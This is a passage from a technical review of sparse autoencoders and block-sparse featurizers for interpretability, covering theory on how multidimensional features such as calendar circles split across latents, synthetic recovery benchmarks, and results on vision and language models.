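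### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether an ordinary dictionary can represent one manifold neatly. They say that an autoencoder captures a manifold if a fixed set of latents reconstructs every point on it to within a small error, and the set is no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold spans.

They prove that capture happens under four conditions, for a manifold that spans $k$ dimensions:

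- Some $k$ decoder directions span exactly the manifold's subspace.
- The dictionary is incoherent, in that the cosine similarity between any two directions is below $1/(2k-1)$.
- The reconstruction error is no larger than the weight on the sparsity penalty.
- An ideal sparse solver chooses the activations, in place of a trained encoder.

The second condition is very strict. For a circle, it limits the similarity between directions to 1/3, so they must be at least 70.5 degrees apart. Three lines in a plane can be at most 60 degrees apart, so a third direction cannot fit. The same is true in higher dimensions, because any $k+1$ lines in $k$ dimensions include a pair with a similarity of at least $1/k$, which is over the limit. The condition therefore assumes that the dictionary has no spare directions in the feature's subspace. A ReLU autoencoder with separate latents for "left" and "right"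 also fails the condition under the usual definition of similarity, which ignores sign. The theorem proves that a compact dictionary would work, but it gives no reason to expect training to find one.

Bhalla and colleagues describe two ways that single-direction latents can fail to capture a manifold. In shattering, different latents respond to different regions of the manifold and are seldom active together. In dilution, many overlapping latents are active at once, and no small group of them accounts for the whole manifold.

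Researchers produced all three outcomes with artificial data. They placed 48 manifolds of eight kinds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space, formed each data point by adding points from a few manifolds, and trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best with about four active latents per data point. With fewer, the manifolds shattered across latents that were also used for unrelated manifolds. With more, redundant latents became active and diluted the code.

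The experiment on a real model used layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and five autoencoder designs: the standard L1 version, TopK, BatchTopK (which applies TopK's limit across a batch of tokens), JumpReLU (which learns a threshold for each latent) and Matryoshka. It included only autoencoders with an explained variance above 0.85. For each known manifold, a greedy search added latents one at a time, always picking the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold spans, so these autoencoders were in the diluted regime. Individual latents responded to particular weekdays. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to every tenth year, tracking the last digit, and others represented the decade.

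Autoencoders that reconstruct the activations well must still represent the circle somewhere in their code. Bhalla and colleagues recovered manifolds afterwards by looking at which latents tend to be active together or to exclude each other, including one they had not known about, for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They call this a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the statistics. Their results show that dilution is common in this model but don't explain why training produces it.

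### How many directions a feature needs

Dalili and Mahdavi approach the question by counting. Take a feature that spans $d$ dimensions and has strength $t$, so that its activations lie on a sphere of radius $t$. Suppose that only $k$ latents may serve this feature on any one input. They look for the smallest number $N$ of decoder directions such that every activation lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of something that $k$ of those directions can produce. For $k < d$, they prove

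$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ depends on $d$, $k$ and how much of the sphere the feature fills.

Consider a feature that lies on a circle, with one latent active at a time. A single-direction latent can produce any point on its line, so it can approximate the parts of the circle close to that line. If the allowed error is 10% of the radius, each line covers points up to 5.7 degrees away on either side, or 11.5 degrees in all. The lines together must cover 180 degrees, which takes 16 of them. For an error of 1%, each line covers only 1.15 degrees, and 158 are needed. If activations cannot be negative, each latent has only half a line and these numbers roughly double.

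The general proof compares areas. Any $k$ directions span a flat space, and the part of the sphere within $\varepsilon$ of that space is a thin band whose area is at most a constant times $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. There are at most $kN^k$ ways to choose up to $k$ directions from a dictionary of $N$. Together, these bands must cover the feature, so $N^k$ has to grow at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{d-k}$. Taking the $k$th root gives the bound. The root appears because a dictionary can reuse the same directions in different combinations.

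Here is the bound for a feature that spans six dimensions, at 10% error and leaving out the constant:

| Latents active for the feature ($k$) | Exponent $(6-k)/k$ | Growth term $(t/\varepsilon)^{(6-k)/k}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 6 | No bound needed | Six directions suffice, with zero error |

The large exponential numbers come from $k = 1$. At $k = 4$, the growth term is already smaller than the six directions a basis would need, so it is uninformative. At $k = d$, the problem disappears because a basis of $d$ directions can produce every point exactly.

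The theorem also assumes that the feature fills a patch of the sphere in its subspace. If the weekdays are seven tight clusters, as Gupta and colleagues argue, seven directions can reconstruct them with one active latent and almost no error. A continuous curve doesn't fill a patch either, unless it is a circle in its own plane. Even if the curve winds through ten dimensions, the number of lines needed to cover it grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. Calendar features may therefore be much easier to reconstruct with single directions than the number of dimensions they span would suggest.

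Dalili and Mahdavi compared the bound with real activations, using 726 reconstructions of calendar-related tokens in GPT-2 that had 90% of their variance in ten dimensions. They approximated each reconstruction with a single rescaled decoder vector, chosen from sets of different sizes. The largest error fell slowly as the sets grew. The theory predicts an error proportional to $N^{-1/9}$ for a set of $N$ vectors, so the error should fall by only about a third between 1 and 35 vectors. The data are compatible with this, but the test is weak because Dalili and Mahdavi fitted the height of the predicted curve to the data, and many other explanations would also produce a slow decline over so short a range.

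Real activations contain many features at once, and the bound is weaker for them. Dalili and Mahdavi extend it by replacing $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon + \eta + \mu s t$, where $\eta$ is the size of the noise, $\mu$ measures the overlap between the subspaces of different features and $s$ is the number of active features. With 20 active features, an overlap of 0.02, no noise and one active latent ($t = 1$), a 10% error becomes an effective error of 50%. For the six-dimensional feature, this reduces the growth term from 100,000 to 32. The feature may still need more directions than this weaker bound guarantees.

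### What an L1 penalty rewards

The covering bound concerns autoencoders that have too few active latents for a feature. Dalili and Mahdavi's second result shows that even when there are enough, and a basis can reconstruct the feature perfectly, an L1 penalty favors adding more directions.

Consider the point $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ on the unit circle, with a penalty weight of 0.1 and the loss

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + 0.1\,\|z\|_1$$

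With two perpendicular directions, the point's coordinates are both 0.707. The penalty shrinks each by 0.1, so the best activations are both 0.607. The reconstruction part of the loss is $\tfrac12(0.1^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.010$ and the penalty is $0.1 \times 1.214 = 0.121$, for a total of about 0.131.

If the diagonal is added as a third direction, one latent with an activation of 0.9 can replace the other two. The reconstruction part is $\tfrac12 \times 0.1^2 = 0.005$ and the penalty is 0.09, for a total of 0.095. The loss falls by more than a quarter, even though two directions were already enough to describe the plane.

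The general proof uses the error left by the basis latents. On any input where all $d$ coordinates are larger than the penalty weight $\lambda$, shrinkage leaves an error of $\lambda$ along every axis. For each unit of activation, slightly activating a new latent adds $\lambda$ to the sparsity penalty and reduces the reconstruction loss by the dot product of the new direction with the remaining error. If the new direction has coordinates $c$ in the basis, and their signs match those of the input, this reduction is $\lambda\|c\|_1$. Since $\|c\|_1$ is greater than 1 for every unit vector except the basis directions and their opposites, adding a latent in any other direction lowers the total loss on some inputs. For the diagonal, the reduction is 0.141 per unit and the added penalty is 0.1.

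Dalili and Mahdavi then show that the average loss falls by at least

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\big(\|c\|_1 - 1\big)^2 \times \Pr(\text{the input is one of these})$$

This guarantee is very conservative. It assumes that the old activations stay the same and only the new one is added, which in the example would save 0.0009 at the diagonal. The best code drops the two old latents and saves 0.036.

A proof that extra directions help is not yet a proof that training adds many of them, because the gains shrink. With evenly spaced lines that may have positive or negative activations, the average loss over the same circle can be worked out exactly:

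| Lines in the plane | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1175 |
| 4 | 0.0997 |
| 8 | 0.0961 |
| 16 | 0.0953 |
| No limit | 0.0950 |

A latent for a missing one-dimensional feature of the same strength would reduce the loss by 0.405 whenever that feature is present. Going from two lines to four on the circle reduces the loss by only about 0.009 per extra line, so the extra lines are a better use of latents only if the circle is at least about 45 times as common as the missing feature. For going from four lines to eight, the circle must be about 450 times as common. Feature frequencies in language vary widely, so this could happen for something as common as dates, but a circle should not keep gaining latents indefinitely. In higher dimensions, adding latents keeps helping for much longer. Halving the gaps between directions takes about twice as many directions on a circle, but about 128 times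 as many on a sphere in eight dimensions, which fits the slow decline that Michaud and colleagues saw on hollow spheres.

### Where the argument weakens

The L1 result compares dictionaries using the best possible activations for each, but a trained autoencoder has to compute its activations with one linear map and a threshold. The theorem would apply at any fixed radius large enough relative to the penalty, so averaging over several radii should not remove the benefit of extra directions. Yet the autoencoders of Michaud and colleagues, which also had an L1 penalty, used only about $2d$ latents when the radius varied. A simple encoder may be unable to compute the activations needed to benefit from more directions.

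The theorem does not cover TopK, which has no penalty on the size of activations. If TopK can keep two signed latents for the circle, two perpendicular directions reconstruct every point with zero error, so adding a diagonal direction cannot improve the reconstruction. Most recent autoencoders use TopK or something similar, so the L1 argument applies mainly to older designs.

For TopK, the relevant result is the covering bound, which depends on how many active latents each feature gets. An autoencoder with an L0 of 120 could give a full basis to each of 20 six-dimensional features. If 60 such features were active, each would get only two latents. Nobody knows how many features are active on a typical token, or how many dimensions most of them have. Engels suspected that most have only one. If so, there may be plenty of latents for the few that have more.

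The bound suggests that a larger budget should reduce splitting, but in the artificial data of Bhalla and colleagues, increasing the budget eventually made the code more diluted. These results are compatible because a small budget forces splitting, and a larger one makes it unnecessary without preventing it. Once TopK has more active latents than it needs, many different combinations reconstruct a circle equally well, and the loss does not favour the compact one. A subspace latent removes this freedom by making its directions switch on together, which is a reason to try one even when the covering bound does not require splitting.

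### Changes between the two versions

Dalili and Mahdavi published their paper in June 2026 and revised it in November. In the revision, they left the covering bound unchanged but drew a considerably narrower conclusion from the L1 result.

In June they argued that a trained dictionary would keep adding directions until every point on the sphere was within an angle of about $\lambda/t$ of one of them, which would take on the order of $(t/\lambda)^{d-1}$ directions. They said ordinary training converges toward this outcome, and wrote of splitting that "it is the optimum that the objective function selects". Their proofs showed only that one more direction lowers the loss. To get from there to exponentially many, they argued informally that the process would repeat. That argument also left out competition from other features, which is the subject of the allocation model. In the November abstract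 they claimed only that adding directions can lower the L1 loss, and that accurate reconstruction under a fixed budget can require exponentially many.

They also corrected the size of the guaranteed gain. The June formula left out the probability factor, which is about 0.22 for the diagonal in the circle example. It therefore applied the saving to every input, although the proof established it only for inputs whose signs match the new direction. The true average saving is larger than either version's figure, so the mistake in the proof does not undermine the conclusion that the diagonal helps.

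The June version also had a theorem on whether a dictionary that contains the basis is stable. It showed that if such a dictionary has an inactive spare direction, rotating the spare far enough lowers the loss. The November version covers only dictionaries whose spare directions are copies of basis directions, but it proves that even the smallest rotation of a copy toward the diagonal lowers the loss, so such a dictionary is not even a local minimum.

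In June, Dalili and Mahdavi also offered the L1 result as the missing explanation for the dilution that Bhalla and colleagues observed. The L1 result can explain only part of that dilution, because the artificial experiments that produced dilution used only TopK.

Their claim about training data also changed. The June version concluded that subspace latents need markedly fewer activations to learn a feature. It compared the number of samples sufficient to estimate a subspace, $128\,d^2\log(2D/\delta)\,t^2/\varepsilon^2$, with the roughly $N\log N$ samples needed before each of $N$ split latents has received at least one example. Here $D$ is the number of dimensions of the activation and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The November abstract presents these as two separate bounds. For a six-dimensional feature in GPT-2, with 10% error and a 5% chance of failure, the first formula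 gives about 4.8 million samples. The second gives about 1.2 million if $N$ is 100,000, so the formulas show no advantage for subspaces at this precision. At 1% error, the formulas give about 480 million samples for the subspace and more than 200 billion for the split dictionary.

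## Block-sparse featurizers and other ways of gating a subspace

Dalili and Mahdavi gate SASA's groups by keeping the ones with the largest norms. In the same month, June 2026, Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire derived nearly the same rule from a statistical model of activations, by working out which code fits the model best. They call the resulting designs block-sparse featurizers (BSFs), where a featurizer is any method that breaks activations into features.

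### Why the best code counts groups

The model comes from Bhalla and colleagues, who treat an activation as a sum of points on a few low-dimensional manifolds. Fel and colleagues add the assumption that each manifold lies in a flat subspace of $r$ dimensions. If the columns of $D_k$ are a perpendicular, unit-length basis for subspace $k$, an activation is

$$x = \sum_k D_k a_k + \varepsilon$$

where most of the $a_k$ are zero and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Each factor is absent with probability $1-q$, which makes $a_k$ exactly zero. With probability $q$ it is present, and $a_k$ is then equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius $R$.

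The best code is the most probable set of $a_k$ given $x$. Taking negative logarithms turns the probabilities into costs that add up. The noise contributes the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$. An absent factor costs $-\log(1-q)$. A present one costs $-\log q + \log V$, where $V$ is the volume of the ball, and this cost is the same wherever in the ball the point lies. Multiplying everything by $\sigma^2$ and dropping constants leaves

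$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\Big\|x - \sum_k D_k a_k\Big\|_2^2 + \lambda\,N(a), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2\log\Big(\frac{1-q}{q}\,V\Big)$$

where $N(a)$ is the number of active groups. A penalty on individual coefficients would count a two-dimensional feature twice, but this one counts it once and leaves its position free.

If the subspaces are orthogonal, minimizing the objective gives a gate on the norm. Switching on group $k$ reduces the first term by half of $\|D_k^\top x\|_2^2$ and adds $\lambda$, so it lowers the objective whenever the norm exceeds $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. With groups of width two, $\sigma = 0.1$, $q = 0.01$ and $R = 3$, the threshold is about 0.40. When subspaces overlap, each group's best values depend on the other groups. Finding the best set of groups is then NP-hard in general, so practical designs have to approximate it.

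The formula for $\lambda$ should not be taken literally, because it compares the probability of being exactly zero with a probability density, which depends on units. Measuring the same activations in units 100 times larger would make $\lambda$ negative, which would reward switching groups on. The general form of the result, a fixed penalty per group, is more reliable. Averaging over the possible positions in the ball, instead of picking the most probable one, also gives a fixed penalty, and this one does not depend on units. In the example, averaging moves the threshold from 0.40 to about 0.46.

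Fel and colleagues show how the penalty depends on the assumed distribution. Replacing the uniform ball with a Gaussian keeps the per-group penalty and adds a penalty on the squared norm of active groups. A density that decays exponentially with the norm gives the sum of group norms, the penalty that Engels's team used in 2024.

The larger gap is that the proof takes the dictionary as given, so it shows how to code an activation once the right subspaces are known, but not whether training will find them. It also assumes that factors occur independently, which calendar words in real text surely do not.

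### The three designs

All three BSFs reconstruct with $\hat{x} = \sum_k D_k a_k$ and allow negative coordinates. They differ in their encoder, decoder constraint and gate.

The vanilla BSF has a free encoder, $p_k = E_k x + b_k$, and keeps the $s$ groups with the largest norms. It is close to SASA apart from its decoder constraint. Dalili and Mahdavi fix the length of every decoder column, while Fel and colleagues require only that the squared entries of each block $D_k$ sum to at most one. Rotating the basis within a group doesn't change that sum, so the constraint is the same for all equivalent bases. Initializing the encoder as a rescaled transpose of the decoder prevents most groups from going dead.

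The Grassmannian BSF uses the same gate but ties the encoder to the decoder and requires perpendicular, unit-length columns within each group:

$$p_k = \gamma\, D_k^\top x, \qquad D_k^\top D_k = I_r$$

Its name comes from the Grassmannian, the space in which every point is a subspace. The columns gradually stop being perpendicular during training, so a standard matrix factorisation makes them perpendicular again every 20 steps. All groups share a single positive number $\gamma$, which corrects the overall scale. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) uses a version without $\gamma$, in which training learns only the decoder blocks.

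In the Grassmannian design, where each group's columns are perpendicular, $\|a_k\|_2$ is exactly the length of the vector the group adds to the reconstruction. This isn't guaranteed for a vanilla group. Suppose its two columns are copies of one direction, each of length 0.71. Activations of (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have norm 1.41, so the gate would rank them equally, even though the first contributes a vector of length 1.41 and the second contributes nothing.

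The tied encoder has a weakness of its own, which shows up when the model for $x$ is put into the formula for $p_k$. Leaving out the noise,

$$p_k = \gamma\Big(a_k + \sum_{j \neq k} D_k^\top D_j\, a_j\Big)$$

The sum is interference from other active groups whose subspaces overlap with this group's subspace. A free encoder can learn rows that avoid some of the interference, while a tied encoder reuses the decoder's directions and can adjust only $\gamma$.

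The group lasso BSF keeps the free encoder but replaces the count with a soft threshold on the norm:

$$a_k = \max\Big(1 - \frac{\theta_k}{\|p_k\|_2},\ 0\Big)\, p_k$$

Each group has a learned threshold $\theta_k$. A group whose norm is below $\theta_k$ becomes zero, and the norm of any other group shrinks by $\theta_k$. The training loss is the squared error plus $\lambda\sum_k\|a_k\|_2$. Fel and colleagues apply this penalty only while the number of active groups is above a target, because they found that easier to control than tuning $\lambda$ alone.

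All three designs also have an auxiliary loss, adapted from Gao and colleagues. It takes the $s$ rejected groups with the largest norms and trains them to reconstruct what the selected groups missed. Without such a loss, a group that a hard gate never selects gets no gradient and cannot improve.

### Exact counts and shrinkage

Keeping the top $s$ groups fixes the number of active groups exactly and leaves the selected activations at full strength. But every token gets $s$ groups regardless of how many features it contains, so a token with few features is assigned extra groups, and a token with many loses those ranked below $s$. Fel and colleagues mention fixing only the total across a batch, as BatchTopK does, but leave this to later work.

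The soft threshold lets the number of active groups vary by token, but it also shrinks the active groups. It scales all coordinates in a group by the same factor, which preserves the group's direction. If the coordinates are (3, 4) and the threshold is 1, the group's length falls from 5 to 4 and its coordinates become (2.4, 3.2). Subtracting 1 from each coordinate separately, as an L1 penalty tends to do, gives (2, 3) and turns the point by about three degrees. For a circular feature, the direction encodes the day or the month, so shrinking the norm does less harm than shrinking each coordinate separately. A free encoder can scale up its outputs to offset the average shrinkage, but it can't correct the shrinkage at every norm, because a threshold of 1 reduces a norm of 10 by a tenth and a norm of 2 by half.

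Group lasso groups also leave most of their width unused. On DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, Fel and colleagues measured how evenly each group's variation was spread over its dimensions. By this measure, groups of width 16 used about 17% of their width in the group lasso design, compared with 60% to 66% in the other two designs. They attribute this to shrinkage, but shrinkage along the norm does not favour any direction, so the limit on decoder size may be a better explanation. If a block's squared entries can sum to no more than one, a single column can have length one, but sixteen equal, perpendicular columns can each have a length of only a quarter. The full-width group then needs activations four times as large for the same contribution, and incurs four times the penalty. Fel and colleagues state this limit only for the vanilla design, but the group lasso needs some limit on the decoder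 too, because otherwise lengthening the columns could reduce the penalty during training.

Ranking by norm also assumes that all groups have the same width. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried a dictionary with 128 groups of width one, 38 of width two and 90 of width three on artificial data. The widest groups were selected too often, and one-dimensional features mostly ended up in groups of width three. This is partly because a random vector's projection onto three dimensions is typically 1.73 times as long as its projection onto one. When they divided each norm by the square root of the width, the bias reversed. A three-dimensional feature with norm 1 then scores 0.58 and ranks below a one-dimensional feature with norm 0.6.

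Subtracting a fixed amount per dimension also failed, as did replacing the count with learned thresholds. The statistical model does imply a larger penalty for wider groups, since the volume $V$ grows with $r$ when $R$ is large. But Jerpelea and Ananthram calculated that a well-sorted mixture of widths would reach a lower loss than equal widths, so the difficulty seems to be reaching that mixture through training. Engels had the same problem in 2024, when training never sorted his shuffled groups. Jerpelea and Ananthram also propose Tournament Top-K, a gate that makes overlapping groups compete, to address features that split between groups.

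### Why a ReLU confines a group to a cone

A ReLU on a group's coordinates would limit the group to the cone between its columns. With perpendicular columns, the cone fills a quarter of the subspace at width two, an eighth at width three and 1/64 at width six. Even if two columns are spread further apart, the cone between them always fills less than half the plane. This limit may partly explain why Engels's team needed several groups for each circle, though this is an inference from the geometry.

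Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that removing the ReLU mattered for every variant. But with signed coordinates, two unrelated features pointing in opposite directions can end up in one latent and produce the same norm, whereas a ReLU would keep them apart.

### SMixAE and mixtures of subspaces

Two other designs from 2026, both for language models, also use multidimensional units. Francel's SMixAE divides its encoder into parts called experts. As Fel and colleagues describe it, an activation goes through these steps:

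1. A linear map and a LeakyReLU produce a long list of numbers. A LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small factor where a ReLU would set them to zero.
2. The list is cut into equal pieces, one for each expert.
3. A further linear map compresses each expert's piece into a bottleneck of $r$ numbers.
4. The gate compares the norms of the bottlenecks across a whole batch of tokens and keeps the largest, so some tokens get more experts than others.
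5. Each surviving bottleneck passes through a matrix of its own and then through a decoder that all experts share.

In this report's terms, the bottleneck is a subspace latent, and the norm gate is close to the vanilla BSF's. The main difference is the nonlinear step before the bottleneck.

Shafran and colleagues use a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a much older statistical model. It assumes that each activation comes from one component, which has a centre and a low-dimensional subspace around it. To reconstruct a new activation, the model averages the components' reconstructions, weighting each by the probability that its component produced the activation.

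The weights in MFA are probabilities that sum to one. They measure uncertainty about which component is responsible for the activation, so they cannot represent two components being present at once. Suppose one component covers the horizontal axis, another covers the vertical axis, and the activation is (1, 1). The components reconstruct (1, 0) and (0, 1), and equal weights give (0.5, 0.5). A BSF would switch on both groups and add their contributions to get (1, 1).

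### Recovering known manifolds

Fel and colleagues tested all these methods on artificial data with 128 known features in a 128-dimensional space. Half the features were line segments. The rest were seven kinds of curved shapes or surfaces, such as circles, spheres and helices, each spanning two or three dimensions. Every data point was the sum of exactly four independently drawn features, with no added noise, and all features had the same average size.

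Each feature was matched to the one group whose activity best predicted its presence. The score was the share of variance in the feature's true contribution that this group reproduced, measured on the data points containing the feature. The ordinary autoencoder was allowed as many latents per feature as the feature has dimensions. A reference method given the correct subspaces scored 0.99.

| Method | $R^2$ as designed | $R^2$ after repair |
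|---|---|---|
| The three BSFs | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.53 | |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The TopK autoencoder baseline is a vanilla BSF with groups of width one. Its activations are also signed, so its low score comes from not grouping latents rather than from a ReLU.

The repair of SMixAE is harder to interpret because Fel and colleagues made two changes and report only their combined effect. They removed the LeakyReLU, and they replaced the batch-wide gate with one that selects a fixed number of groups per data point. The cone argument they give for the first change does not strictly apply here, since an expert with rectified units for right, left, up and down can subtract left from right and down from up in its bottleneck, and so recover any point in the plane. The new gate could account for much of the gain, because a fixed count suits data in which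 every point has exactly four features. Francel had already noted that SMixAE does badly on this kind of task.

The repair for MFA keeps the learned subspaces but selects several for each activation and fits their contributions jointly. The subspaces were therefore usable, and the averaging was the main problem. Fel and colleagues call the repair a heuristic because the repaired method no longer follows the statistical model it was trained under.

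These scores may not carry over well to language models. The features' dimensions add up to about 237, less than twice the dimension of the space. The synthetic circles that Engels's team used were far more crowded, and about four times as many were active at once. Fel and colleagues also report each method at its best settings, which for the vanilla BSF included four active groups, the true number of active features. This advantage can't fully explain its score, because the group lasso BSF doesn't fix the number of active groups and scored about as well.

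Jerpelea and Ananthram got a lower figure on very similar data. Their Grassmannian BSF averaged 0.77, while an ordinary autoencoder with the same number of parameters scored 0.36. Grouping the ordinary autoencoder's latents after training, with the better of two methods, raised its score to 0.65 and closed most of the gap.

### Curves and dimensions in vision models

The main evidence for BSFs on real networks comes from vision. InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has neurons that each respond to curves at a narrow range of orientations, and ordinary sparse autoencoders divide the orientations among latents similarly. Fel and colleagues found a single Grassmannian group of width 16 that is active at every orientation. As a curve rotates through 360 degrees, 59% of the variance in the group's contribution follows a simple circle, 18% repeats every 180 degrees, and 12% repeats every 120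 degrees. To check that the faster cycles were real, Fel and colleagues fed the same group an artificial input containing only the simple circle and matched noise, and each faster cycle then carried just 0.04% of the variance.

Fel and colleagues also measured how many dimensions a typical group uses in DINOv3. They used the stable rank, which divides a group's total variance by the variance along its strongest axis, so variances of 4, 2 and 2 give a stable rank of 2. The average settled between two and four even when groups were 16 wide, and they conclude that concepts in DINOv3 are roughly three-dimensional.

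That conclusion depends on the measure, because the stable rank gives little weight to weaker axes. If each cycle of the curve group spreads evenly over two axes, the three main cycles occupy six dimensions, yet the group's stable rank is only about 3.4. The measure behind the 60% to 66% figure is more sensitive to weak axes, and it implies that groups of width 16 use about ten dimensions. Neither measure can distinguish one three-dimensional feature from three separate features that share a group. "Two to four" therefore fairly describes where most of the variation lies and is a useful guide to choosing a width for vision models.

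### BSFs on a language model

Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would be a poor fit if applied directly to language, because the structure of language may be hierarchical or unfold over time, but others have tried it. The model card *bsf_070926* describes a vanilla BSF trained in July 2026 on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba. It has 4,096 groups of width 64, with 16 active per token, and explains 86.5% of the variance. However, the 16 active groups supply 1,024 numbers to reconstruct an activation of 4,096, which makes that figure less impressive.

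Only 362 of the groups are live, and about eight always-on groups carry roughly half of the energy. A norm gate can produce this pattern by itself, since groups that are selected early get most of the training signal and keep being selected. The auxiliary loss in the original BSFs is meant to counter this, but the card lists squared error as the only loss.

The featurizer in a second card, *bsf_071226*, changes the gate to balance the use of groups. It ranks each group by its norm plus a bias, which rises for groups active on fewer than one token in 10,000 and falls for those active on more than half. With 2,048 groups it explains 84.8% of the variance. The bias still applies after training, so a group with norm 3 and a bias of 2 is selected ahead of a group with norm 4 and no bias. An active group is therefore no longer a reliable sign that its feature is strongly present.

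## Features that still split or merge across subspace latents

A subspace latent should hold one whole feature and nothing else. Even on artificial data that suits the design, training often splits one feature between two latents or puts several unrelated features in one latent. Jerpelea and Ananthram examined both problems in August 2026, using the Grassmannian BSF, whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder.

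### Recovery on artificial data

They used nearly the same artificial data as Fel and colleagues, with 128 features, half of them straight lines, and four features in each sample. The model had 256 groups of width three and kept four per sample. These settings are generous because there are two groups for every feature, each group is wide enough for any feature, and there are as many active groups as active features.

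Jerpelea and Ananthram compared the BSF with an ordinary autoencoder of equal size. They tested the ordinary autoencoder as trained, and again after each of two methods had grouped its latents by which ones tend to be active together. The score was again the share of a feature's variance that its best-matching group reproduced. In a second dataset, some features tended to occur together.

| Method | Mean $R^2$, independent features | Mean $R^2$, correlated features |
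|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Same, grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Same, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Grassmannian BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The ungrouped autoencoder is a weak baseline because a single direction can reproduce at most half the variance of an evenly filled circle. Grouping its latents after training is a stronger baseline, but it does worse when features are correlated. It relies on co-occurrence statistics, in which two features that often occur together look much like two parts of one feature. The BSF's score did not change when features were correlated. This difference matters for language because related features, such as days and months, often appear in the same text.

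### Splits that vary with the random seed

Jerpelea and Ananthram then trained ten BSFs that differed only in their random seed, and counted how many groups each feature needed to reach an $R^2$ of 0.8. The count was always one, two or more than eight, and they treat more than eight as a failure. Every feature needed only one group in at least one run, so the design can represent each feature in a single group.

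The autoencoders almost always recovered lines, spheres, helices and tori (doughnut shapes) well, but recovered circles, flat disks and Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets) well only in some runs. The inconsistent results for circles are not encouraging for calendar features, although the circles in real calendar features also vary in radius.

The runs otherwise agreed well. Jerpelea and Ananthram compared the groups from two runs by their activity and found that most groups had one clear counterpart in the other run. The exceptions were mainly groups whose features tend to split. The pattern was much the same for correlated features.

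The features that ordinary autoencoders learn also depend on the seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller set recurred in almost none. The unstable latents still spanned much the same subspace each time, which suggests that each run learned a different basis for it.

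A subspace latent avoids this ambiguity in principle, because its basis is arbitrary. But the region Gerasimov and colleagues found is far too large for one group. Its effective dimension is about 60% that of the whole space, or more than 450 dimensions if the model is GPT-2 small.

Stability tests also need careful initialisation. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of archetypal autoencoders, an earlier design, to runs that started from the same initial values. For subspace latents on language models, Dalili and Mahdavi report how much SASA's scores vary across several seeds, but similar scores don't show that each run learns the same groups.

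### How two groups come to share a feature

Jerpelea and Ananthram tried dictionaries of 128, 256 and 512 groups, and features split at every size, even with exactly one group per feature, so dictionary size does not explain the splits.

Raising the number of active groups from four to six and then eight worsened the splitting. With eight, no feature fit in a single group. This resembles the dilution in ordinary TopK autoencoders that have more active latents than they need. It could be a serious problem for language models, where the right number of active groups is unknown and probably varies from token to token.

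Groups that share a feature tend to cover different axes, in nearly perpendicular subspaces, whereas ordinary latents that share a circle each cover a different arc. Suppose a feature varies along three axes, and one group covers the first two while another covers the third. For the point $(2/3, 1/3, 2/3)$, the first group alone leaves a squared error of 0.44 and the second alone leaves 0.56, while a single group covering all three axes would leave no error.

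Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. They measured overlap as $\|D_A^\top D_B\|_F^2$, which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 3 for identical subspaces of width three. Around the third pass through the data, the two groups in a pair began to respond to the same feature. Their overlap rose to about 0.3, twice the level for random pairs but a tenth of the maximum. They were therefore never copies of each other, unlike the duplicate columns in the 2024 project. The overlap then fell until the two subspaces were almost perpendicular.

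Jerpelea and Ananthram guess that both groups start by learning the feature's strongest axes. Each group gets gradient only from samples on which it is active, which reinforces any existing differences between them. Once they separate, each covers variation that the other misses, so the training objective doesn't favor removing either one.

They say they don't fully understand the process. Two groups with different axes reconstruct a feature best when both are active. But a model with four active groups for four features must neglect one feature if it uses two groups on another. The paired groups are seldom active together, though more often than they would be by chance.

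It is also unclear why training doesn't repair the splits. When only one group of a pair is active, the axis it lacks remains in the reconstruction error, which should pull any spare column in the active group towards that axis. Jerpelea and Ananthram also found that neither the auxiliary loss nor a schedule that changes the number of active groups during training contributed much to the splitting.

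Training details may matter more than the design. Fel and colleagues reported a mean recovery of at least 0.93 for the Grassmannian BSF on nearly the same data, so few features could have split. They trained for a few hundred passes through the data, chose the best settings from a sweep, and included the scaling factor $\gamma$ that Jerpelea and Ananthram left out. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

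### Evidence on splitting in SASA

Dalili and Mahdavi saw little splitting on their own artificial data, which had 256 features in 768 dimensions, with four active at a time. They counted how many of SASA's groups were needed to span 90% of each feature's subspace. With groups of width 16, features of up to 12 dimensions needed 1.0 groups on average, and 16-dimensional features needed 1.2. With groups of width eight, 16-dimensional features needed 2.1, where the minimum is two. SASA's encoder is separate from its decoder, which may reduce splitting, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

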